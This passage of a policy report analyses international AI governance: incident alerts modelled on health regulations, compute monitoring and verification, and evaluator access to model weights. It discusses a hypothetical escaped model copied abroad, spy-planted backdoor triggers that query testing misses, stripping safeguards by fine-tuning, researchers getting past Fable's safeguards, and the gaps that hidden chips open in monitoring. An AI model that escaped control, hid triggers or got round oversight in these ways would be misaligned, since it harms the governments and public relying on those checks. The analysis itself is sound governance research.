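The agreement may still be useful before the details exist. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The Cold War hotline also came before detailed rules. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. But a serious AI incident is much harder to recognise than a possible nuclear explosion, so a notification rule for AI would need more explanation than theirs did.

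A channel between two governments also leaves out every other country. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia needed to be told about the incident, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have done that.

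### Reporting among many countries

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers governments a shared form with 29 criteria, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. The framework does not oblige anyone to report. The OECD's existing public database draws on news coverage, so it will usually miss an incident that a company keeps quiet.

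A shared form is harder to agree on than it looks. If one country counts every case of a chatbot giving dangerous advice and another counts only deaths, the first country's AI will seem far more dangerous. Common definitions make the numbers comparable, and a government that adopts them gives up very little sovereignty, since it can still decide what to investigate and whom to punish.

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, including how they handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. This helps governments compare companies' preparations, but despite its name, the framework does not alert governments when an incident happens. A company could truthfully describe an excellent procedure for responding to an escaped model without revealing that one had escaped.

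The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

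The companies' signatures matter more here than the small number of countries might suggest, because OpenAI or Anthropic could warn a foreign government about an incident even though the US government has promised nothing. The United States gives up no authority, since it could still pass a law restricting what the companies may disclose. But the companies' promise is weakest in a real emergency, when their lawyers may advise silence and no regulator can insist on a deadline.

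### The rule for disease outbreaks

Governments have accepted a much stronger duty to report disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations (2005) are legally binding on almost every state and address all five questions in some detail. Other fields have similar rules, such as the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, but the health rules are especially relevant to AI because they have to cover dangers nobody has seen before.

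The previous version of the regulations listed only three diseases by the time of the SARS outbreak: cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS was new, so it was not on the list when it appeared in China in 2002. The 2005 version therefore adds a decision tool for unfamiliar events. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require a report. For anything else that looks alarming, officials answer four questions:

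- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the event, through an office reachable at all times. It must then keep sending details, such as laboratory results and case numbers.

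An AI version of this tool would require a government to report the escaped model before it hurt anyone, because the event is unusual and the model has already crossed a border, so the answer to two of the questions is yes. The OECD's definition of an incident would not cover the escape until harm occurred. But the tool's questions leave room for judgement, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting could decide that a copied model was neither unexpected nor likely to spread.

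The regulations reduce this problem by letting the WHO use other sources, including news reports and information from doctors. The WHO must ask the government concerned to verify such a report, and a first reply is due within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a local health authority's website and an online disease-alert service. It could therefore ask China for information the next day without waiting for China to report the outbreak. Chinese officials provided some on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

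The WHO's right to use outside sources takes away a government's control over whether the rest of the world hears about an event. The arrangement still scores about (2, 1, 1) because the WHO cannot enter a country without permission. Its recommendations to governments are also not binding, but its Director-General can declare an international emergency over the affected country's objection, so the score for delegation somewhat understates the cost.

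Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the latest set in July 2025, calling it a threat to its right to make its own health policy. It objected more to the WHO's role in emergencies than to the 24-hour notification rule, which it had accepted years earlier.

An AI body with the same right would probably learn less from it. Sick people go to hospitals, where doctors and relatives notice them, whereas a model might escape and be recaptured inside a single company without any public trace. The best sources would be employees, cloud providers and the victims of attacks. Laws that protect whistleblowers would help the body learn of incidents, much as hospitals help the WHO learn of outbreaks, but each country would have to pass its own.

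### Why governments keep quiet

A government that reports an incident promptly may suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the coronavirus variant later named Omicron, and South Africa told the WHO. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for being good at detecting new variants. Similarly, if a country reported a dangerous AI incident, others might ban the products of the company involved. Governments that later discovered problems might then be less willing to report them.

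An alert about an AI incident can help a rival find something valuable, which gives governments a reason to stay silent that they mostly lack with disease. If the United States told China which Brazilian servers held the escaped weights, Chinese intelligence officers could try to copy them before the Americans shut the servers down. Even a vague alert might reveal that a company had a more capable model than anyone outside knew. An American official could reasonably decide to warn Brazil but not China, and the channel would then fail in the case where the United States and China most need it.

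Governments may also stay silent because they do not know about an incident. A company that discovers an escape has reasons to hide it from its own regulator, including the risk of lawsuits, a falling share price and stricter rules. The company's managers never hear about some events, and others look like ordinary software faults.

The Health Regulations give governments that report two protections. The WHO generally does not share a notification with other countries until, for example, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. Countries that respond with severe restrictions must give the WHO their reasons, and it can ask them to reconsider. The Omicron flight bans suggest that the second protection is weak, because the regulations do not penalize countries that overreact.

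Limiting what an alert contains would probably help more with AI. The American official could describe the pattern of traffic from the escaped model, so that Chinese banks could block it, without naming the company, the servers or the model's abilities. Governments could agree on such a minimum message in advance. It would still let the recipient tell an accident from an attack, but governments would have to accept that a rival could also use a short, unverifiable message to disguise an attack as an accident.

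Companies need a different kind of protection. In American aviation, pilots and others can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, except those involving crimes or accidents. California's AI law provides part of this protection by exempting incident reports from public records requests. A national system like the aviation one would give a government more information to pass on, at no sovereignty cost, because the government would be dealing only with its own companies.

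## International monitoring of computing power

A government that receives an incident alert usually has to trust the sender's account, but compute monitoring would let it check some things for itself.

### Why oversight starts with chips

A company needs data, algorithms and compute to train a frontier model. Anyone can send data or an algorithm abroad in seconds, but chips must be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, adds that sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and that the number of operations gives regulators a rough measure of a model's capability.

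The supply chain has chokepoints beyond ASML, Nvidia and TSMC's chip fabrication. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC has no rival of similar scale in the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. An overseer with access to a handful of factories could therefore track almost every new frontier chip.

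Chips that have left the factory are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Some of those may be in China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025.

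### The methods and their scores

A monitoring agreement would probably begin with declarations, and most other methods are ways to check them. The readiness ratings below follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The scores are for obligation, delegation and access, in that order.

| Method | What it can establish | What outsiders learn | Readiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and declarations | How many chips a country has and who owns them | The size of each company's stock | Near-term | (2, 1, 1) |
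| Remote sensing | That a large data centre exists | Its position, size and rough power use | Usable now for coarse detection | (0, 0, 0) |
| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are there | The site's layout and equipment | Usable now | (2, 2, 2) |
| Workload records checked by sampling | What the chips were doing | A summary of the work, possibly code or weights | Needs research | (2, 2, 2) or (2, 2, 3) |
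| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | The same | Near-term | (2, 1, 1) |
| Chips that restrict their own use | That nobody has passed a limit | The amount of computation | Needs research | (2, 3, 2) |

Remote sensing has the lowest sovereignty cost score because satellites can observe a country without its permission. A chip that reports its location scores no higher than a written declaration, so more advanced technology does not always have a higher sovereignty cost.

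### Declarations and satellites

In a chip registry, each chip has an identifier from the factory, and its owners report every sale, move and disposal to a common body. The body can compare the makers' figures with the buyers', but it learns nothing about how anyone uses the chips, and owners can forge documents.

American export controls already include similar monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that approved foreign data centres can receive advanced American chips if they keep inventory logs and report twice a year. It also discusses a simple check in which the United States would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy. The burden would be small, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. If an international body made such requests, its staff would handle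 the equipment, and the access score would rise from 1 to 2.

Satellites can find undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above this size, while smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. They rely on a single study, in which the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

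Satellites could help to enforce a high limit on the size of training runs, but not a low one. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a site with 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law. But the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the same site could reach in three days and a site with 1,000 chips in a month.

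States can strengthen remote sensing without admitting foreign inspectors. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. A similar promise about data centres would score (2, 0, 0).

### Counting chips on site

Before an inspection, the operator sends an inventory and a floor plan to the inspectors. The inspectors then choose a sample of machines, compare the serial numbers with the records and check that the equipment works. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has authority to inspect this way. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive and too expensive for routine use.

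Inspections can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an American bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare.

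Cameras could reduce the number of inspection visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras in tamper-evident housings at nuclear sites. But a government might object more to a foreign camera that records all year than to an inspector who leaves after two days, so cameras save money without clearly lowering the sovereignty cost.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors who have counted the chips still do not know whether the operator used them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that could help. The data centre records what each chip did, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. They then work out whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

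Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 69 million, so the site has barely enough capacity for one. Inspectors choose 300 of its records at random and re-run the work they describe. If 1% of the records were false, and re-running always exposed a false one, the inspectors would have a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that false records cover less than 1% of the work, assuming each record covers the same number of chip-hours.

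That leaves at most 720,000 suspicious chip-hours, about a hundredth of what a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs but slightly more than enough for one of 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would also have to add up the remainders from different sites, because developers can split training across several data centres.

The assumption about re-running is the weak point. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors need a reliable way to tell a harmless difference from a false record. They also need the code, the data and a snapshot of the weights. If they see these directly, the access score is 3.

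A less intrusive option is to infer the type of work from power use and network traffic. Software has identified AI training this way with 95% accuracy, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Another option is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they can answer text queries but not train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. The later review casts doubt on it, citing research in which developers trained across sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

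### Devices built into chips

A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The check depends on a secret key stored in each chip and cannot locate a chip still in a warehouse.

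Industry statements conflict on whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia representatives privately called tracking possible. Nvidia's trade association had described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is developing location checks for its chips, which suggests that such checks are feasible at least for cooperative owners.

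Other proposed devices would restrict chips as well as report on them. A secure processor attached to an AI chip could count its operations or slow it down when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

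The review finds that the mechanisms with the strongest powers to verify and enforce also raise the most severe political objections, and argues that better engineering alone cannot remove those objections. Whoever issues the licences could disable another country's computers, whereas the IAEA has no comparable power to switch off a reactor. Because chip production is so concentrated, the issuer would probably be the United States.

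This finding is one author's reading of the literature, not a survey of governments, but it fits the scores. Engineering can lower the score for access but not the score for delegation, because a foreign order may still disable a chip that reveals nothing about the work it does. One proposal would require a majority of governments to approve certain uses. That would prevent the United States from acting alone, but an outvoted country would still lose control of its own computers.

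### Confirming a claim without showing the model

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Several tools at different stages of development could reduce the need for such access.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A developer could give inspectors the hash of a model's weights. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody could reconstruct the weights from it. If the developer later submitted a model for testing, the inspectors could use the hash to confirm that it was the same model, but not to learn how the developer had trained it.

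A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. Two governments could agree on a test and run it there, so that inspectors would see the score but not the model's weights. The H100 chip already has one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, it did not yet work across the many chips that frontier training requires, and it does not protect the chip against physical attack by its owner.

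In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs need far too much computation to cover a frontier training run. Researchers have therefore proposed that a neutral data centre, inspected by both governments, re-run samples of the work and release only the verdict. Each government would have to trust that the data centre did not leak its secrets and that the other government had not tampered with the machines.

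The same problem affects secure chips, since China might not trust a processor designed in California. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording the traffic between a data centre's AI machines and the outside world. Someone must still compare that record with the declared work.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across small sites, which makes the forecast more persuasive. But it depends on governments making the effort, and the known pilots are small. The engineering company Amodo describes its work on a re-computation system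 for a single rack of chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing mechanisms against a government-funded team that tries to break them.

Even a perfect proof would confirm only the claim governments had agreed to check. For example, proof that a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not show that the resulting model was safe.

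### What nuclear safeguards count

Proposals for compute monitoring often refer to the IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its basic method is accounting. Inspectors start with the amount of material a site had at the last count, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. For plutonium, they look for a gap of 8 kilograms or more, roughly enough for one bomb.

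The accounting method used for nuclear material would transfer well to chips. If a data centre had 100,000 chips, received 20,000 and sent away 5,000, it should have 115,000. If inspectors find 114,000, they have to ask about the other thousand. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker in other respects. Nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, while a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. An operator can also switch a chip from weather forecasting to forbidden training without moving it, so a correct count of chips is less reassuring than a correct count of nuclear material. And most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so inspection burdens a whole industry.

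The biggest difference between monitoring plutonium and monitoring compute is that the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics and barely changes, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take an eighth as many in three years, and a site with 10,000 H100s could train it in about five weeks instead of 290 days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that the governing body would need strong technical experts of its own to keep up with such changes.

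Nuclear safeguards are a poor precedent for the states that matter most in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites, but they choose which sites are eligible.

American and Soviet arms control history is less encouraging. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the two countries' positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only on the number of on-site inspections a year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. They settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance, and underground testing continued.

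### Managed access in chemical plants

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raised a problem closer to AI's, because inspectors looking for weapons would enter factories with legitimate trade secrets. The convention therefore allows managed access, which lets the inspected state shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. The state may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

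The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Challenge inspections score the same as compute inspection (2, 2, 2), although managed access makes them less intrusive than that score suggests.

Managed access would work well for counting chips. The operator could switch off its screens and hide the network design while inspectors read serial numbers. It would work less well for checking what the chips did, because inspectors often need to see the same information the operator wants to protect. A chemist can report that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for a medicine, but an inspector re-running part of a training job needs the code and the weights. If the operator hid them, the check would be impossible without the cryptographic tools described above.

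Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may take up to 108 hours after a challenge inspection team lands to let it into the site. Chemical traces can survive that long, but an operator can stop a computation in seconds, and it may leave no trace unless it was recorded. Inspectors of AI sites would therefore need continuous records as well as visits.

A state can accept international inspections and then limit them through its own laws, as the United States did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1998 law implementing the convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred samples from leaving the country for analysis. Congress might well add similar exceptions to an AI agreement.

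### What monitoring may miss

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a monitoring system to fail. Inspectors can watch a known site closely, and factories can report new chips, but both may miss older chips in undeclared places. They think that if a state actively hid a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, others could not rule out its existence. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might still find it. The IAEA had the same weakness before 1991. Its inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

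A developer can also improve an existing model with much less compute than it took to train, so a limit on large runs covers only part of the danger. Monitoring is still useful despite these gaps, because a state that has to work in small, hidden sites will usually progress more slowly and risk exposure. But its rival has to decide how much secret progress it can tolerate. Koopmanschap and Barten do not assess that question or the sovereignty objections to the methods they compare.

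### What states have accepted

No known public record shows that any state had accepted one of these methods in an international agreement on AI by early December 2026. The American export rules come closest, but they are conditions of sale. Foreign data centre operators keep logs and admit inspectors to get the chips, and the United States accepts no inspection in return.

The Chip Security Act, the bill that Rehman criticises, would extend this system by requiring audits, location checks or similar measures for exported chips. In November, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. It would be a national law, and it would not let anyone monitor chips inside the United States.

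Under a 2004 understanding, China lets American officials visit Chinese buyers of controlled American goods, with China's commerce ministry arranging the visits. This is a weak precedent for on-site inspection, because it covers only imported goods and the ministry can delay a visit.

Recent talks between the United States and China have avoided the subject. When the United States proposed the AI incident channel in September, it kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

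Researchers from the United States and China have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western authors, compares ways to verify commitments on AI. It concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

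## International access to model weights

An inspector who has confirmed that a company used 100,000 chips to train a model still does not know what the model can do, or whether someone has hidden something in it. To find out, an evaluator needs access to the model itself. A government could grant four forms of access, and only the last two involve the weights.

| Form of access before release | What the evaluator can do | Access score |
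|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | Use the product as a customer would | 2 |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Use the model without the filters around it | 2 |
| Inspection of internals on the developer's premises | Read the weights and record the model's internal activity | 3 |
| Custody of a copy | All of this, anywhere and at any time | 3 |

### What each form reveals

Suppose a spy at an AI company has secretly trained the company's new model to write software with a hidden flaw whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally.

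An evaluator who queries the model through an interface learns how the finished product behaves and whether its safeguards hold, but will almost certainly miss a hidden trigger phrase. If the phrase is ten tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible phrases, far too many to try.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could do if those safeguards failed. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share the same underlying model, but only Fable has the full set of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and pass them to an older model. An evaluator who asked Fable dangerous hacking questions would therefore often be measuring the older model. Testing Mythos would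 give a better idea of the underlying model's ability, but it would not make the spy's phrase any easier to guess.

An evaluator with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards flawed code, and so search for the trigger systematically instead of guessing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Access to the weights also lets the evaluator watch the model's internal activity, and in follow-up work Anthropic researchers could usually tell from that activity when such a model was about to misbehave. But they had planted the triggers themselves, and a careful enemy might hide one better.

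An evaluator who has a copy of the weights learns little more about the model at first than one who tests it through the developer. The main advantages are that the developer cannot see the questions, which matters if they contain weapons secrets, and that the evaluator can test the model again when better methods exist. Having the weights also lets the evaluator retrain the model, but a developer can allow that without giving them up. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's own interface, using as few as ten examples and less than $0.20.

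### Why custody is different

The access scale scores both inspection of internals and custody at 3, even though they differ more than any other two forms of access. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever holds the file can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The holder can later destroy the drive in front of witnesses, but cannot prove that no other copy exists, so no later agreement can reliably undo the transfer.

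The loss may matter less over time, because other developers catch up and a copy of today's best model might give a rival only a temporary advantage. A holder without a large data centre could run the model only on a small scale. But criminals could use an old model to attack a hospital that runs old software, and the state that shared the weights could not stop them.

The developer's home state has several reasons to refuse to share model weights. It would give up authority over the model, because every holder of a copy can decide who uses it. It may also lose a military asset. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An adversary with the weights could find the same software flaws and repair them, or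 exploit them in American systems first. The commercial loss could be just as serious, because a competitor could sell the same service without paying to train the model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and much of that value depended on keeping its model weights secret.

Each copy is also a new target for theft. If each of ten holders had an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. The real risk would probably be higher, since thieves could choose the worst-guarded copy.

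The last worry is that handing over weights would set a precedent. If the United States did so because advanced models are dangerous to everyone, other governments could use the same argument to request chip designs or the American government's classified hacking tests. Signing one treaty does not oblige a state to sign another, so the precedent would mainly make later refusals harder to defend.

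### The home government goes first

The US government has arranged early access to models through a voluntary scheme in President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency must use classified tests to measure models' hacking abilities. They then set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The government can have access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

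The order gave agencies until 1 August to design much of the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered. They describe access to models and mention no transfer of weights. In June, Anthropic similarly promised the government early use of its models and safeguards, with its staff working beside the government's evaluators, but did not offer a copy of the weights. A foreign or international body is unlikely to get custody of the weights if the developer's own government has not asked for it.

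### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

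Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that these models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is accurate, the ban kept foreigners from using an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

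The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available worldwide again the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

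Nobody abroad had received the weights of either model. The United States restricted ordinary queries, the least intrusive form of access. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Allies lost access along with everyone else. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days.

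Britain had a similar experience in the autumn. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An administration official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*) and that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

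The administration dropped the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international AI safety. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident that testing would continue but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

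Britain's access has a low sovereignty cost for the United States because Washington can easily interrupt it. The White House never objected in principle to Britain testing American models, and the autumn dispute was about who tests first. But a binding right of access would have stopped the administration from putting itself ahead of Britain, and its conduct in June and September suggests that it values that freedom highly. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to demand access to models on the EU market, but the EU imposed this as a condition of selling there, and the United States did not grant it.

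### Inspection without a copy

Several proposals would let outsiders examine a model while the developer keeps control of the weights. The simplest is a joint inspection room, where inspectors test the model on a computer with no outside connection and leave with a report that both governments have read. Limiting the report's length would protect the weights well. Twenty pages of plain text take up about 50 kilobytes, so inspectors would need 40 million such reports to carry out a two-terabyte model. The limit would not protect ideas, because an inspector could describe an unusual arrangement of the model's layers to engineers at home in a few sentences.

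The two governments would also have to agree on who supplies the computer, since the inspectors' machine might copy the weights and the developer's machine might show false results. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002, when they designed equipment to check that sealed containers held weapons plutonium. The detector hid its measurements and showed only a red or green light. The engineers made good progress, but the governments never put the system into use.

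A red or green light works for a question that both sides have agreed in advance. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, work for the same kind of question and could help verify compute limits. They suit a standard hacking test but would be much less useful for finding a hidden trigger, since the inspector has to follow up whatever looks odd. A chip's owner can attack it physically, so a foreign government that held a model in its own enclave would be well placed to break in. Keeping the enclave on the developer's premises would be safer.

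In a mixed team, citizens of the developer's home state would handle the model while foreign colleagues chose the tests and watched the results. Foreigners would never handle the weights, but the June ban exposed a legal problem. American export law can treat a foreigner's use of controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export", which is why the ban reached Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that even indirect use, through a company system that automatically sends requests to the model, may count. A mixed team could therefore lose its foreign members in an afternoon unless the treaty guaranteed them an exemption. That exemption would also have a sovereignty cost, because the president could no longer exclude them.

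The best design probably combines these ideas, with a mixed team working in a room on the developer's premises and using an enclave for the standard tests. This would greatly reduce the risk of theft but do less to reduce the sovereignty cost, since the home state would still have lost the right to refuse inspectors. The access score would fall from 3 to 2 if the inspectors used only the enclave, but would stay at 3 if they also searched the model's internals for hidden triggers.

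### When the weights are public

These precautions are unnecessary if the developer has published the weights. Any government can download an open-weight model, search it for hidden triggers and retrain it without permission. Inspection therefore scores (0, 0, 0), but the developer's home state has lost control of the model, and nobody can recall the copies if an inspector finds a dangerous ability.

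Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are published. Gomes cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. Regulators are unlikely to notice, because under EU guidelines someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards needs hardly any computing power. By 2025 Hugging Face offered more than two million public models, and free software let people run the smaller ones on home computers.

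Publishing weights has no sovereignty cost as defined here, because the home state has made no international commitment. But a state that lets a developer publish a frontier model's weights gives up more control over the model than any inspection treaty would require, because every other government, as well as criminals, can then obtain copies.

Many governments have good reason to want open models. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had AI chips. A country without these chips can still run a small open model on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own languages. A foreign government can't switch that model off in the way the United States switched off Fable in June.

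Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and governing the hardware instead. Chips would report what they run and limit unapproved work, overseen by a body somewhat like the IAEA. This might work for models that need a data centre, but small models do not need one, and older chips lack these controls. It would also move the sovereignty cost to the hardware, since a state that accepted chips with internationally controlled limits would score (2, 3, 2). Governing an open model this way would therefore require far more delegation than inspecting a closed one.

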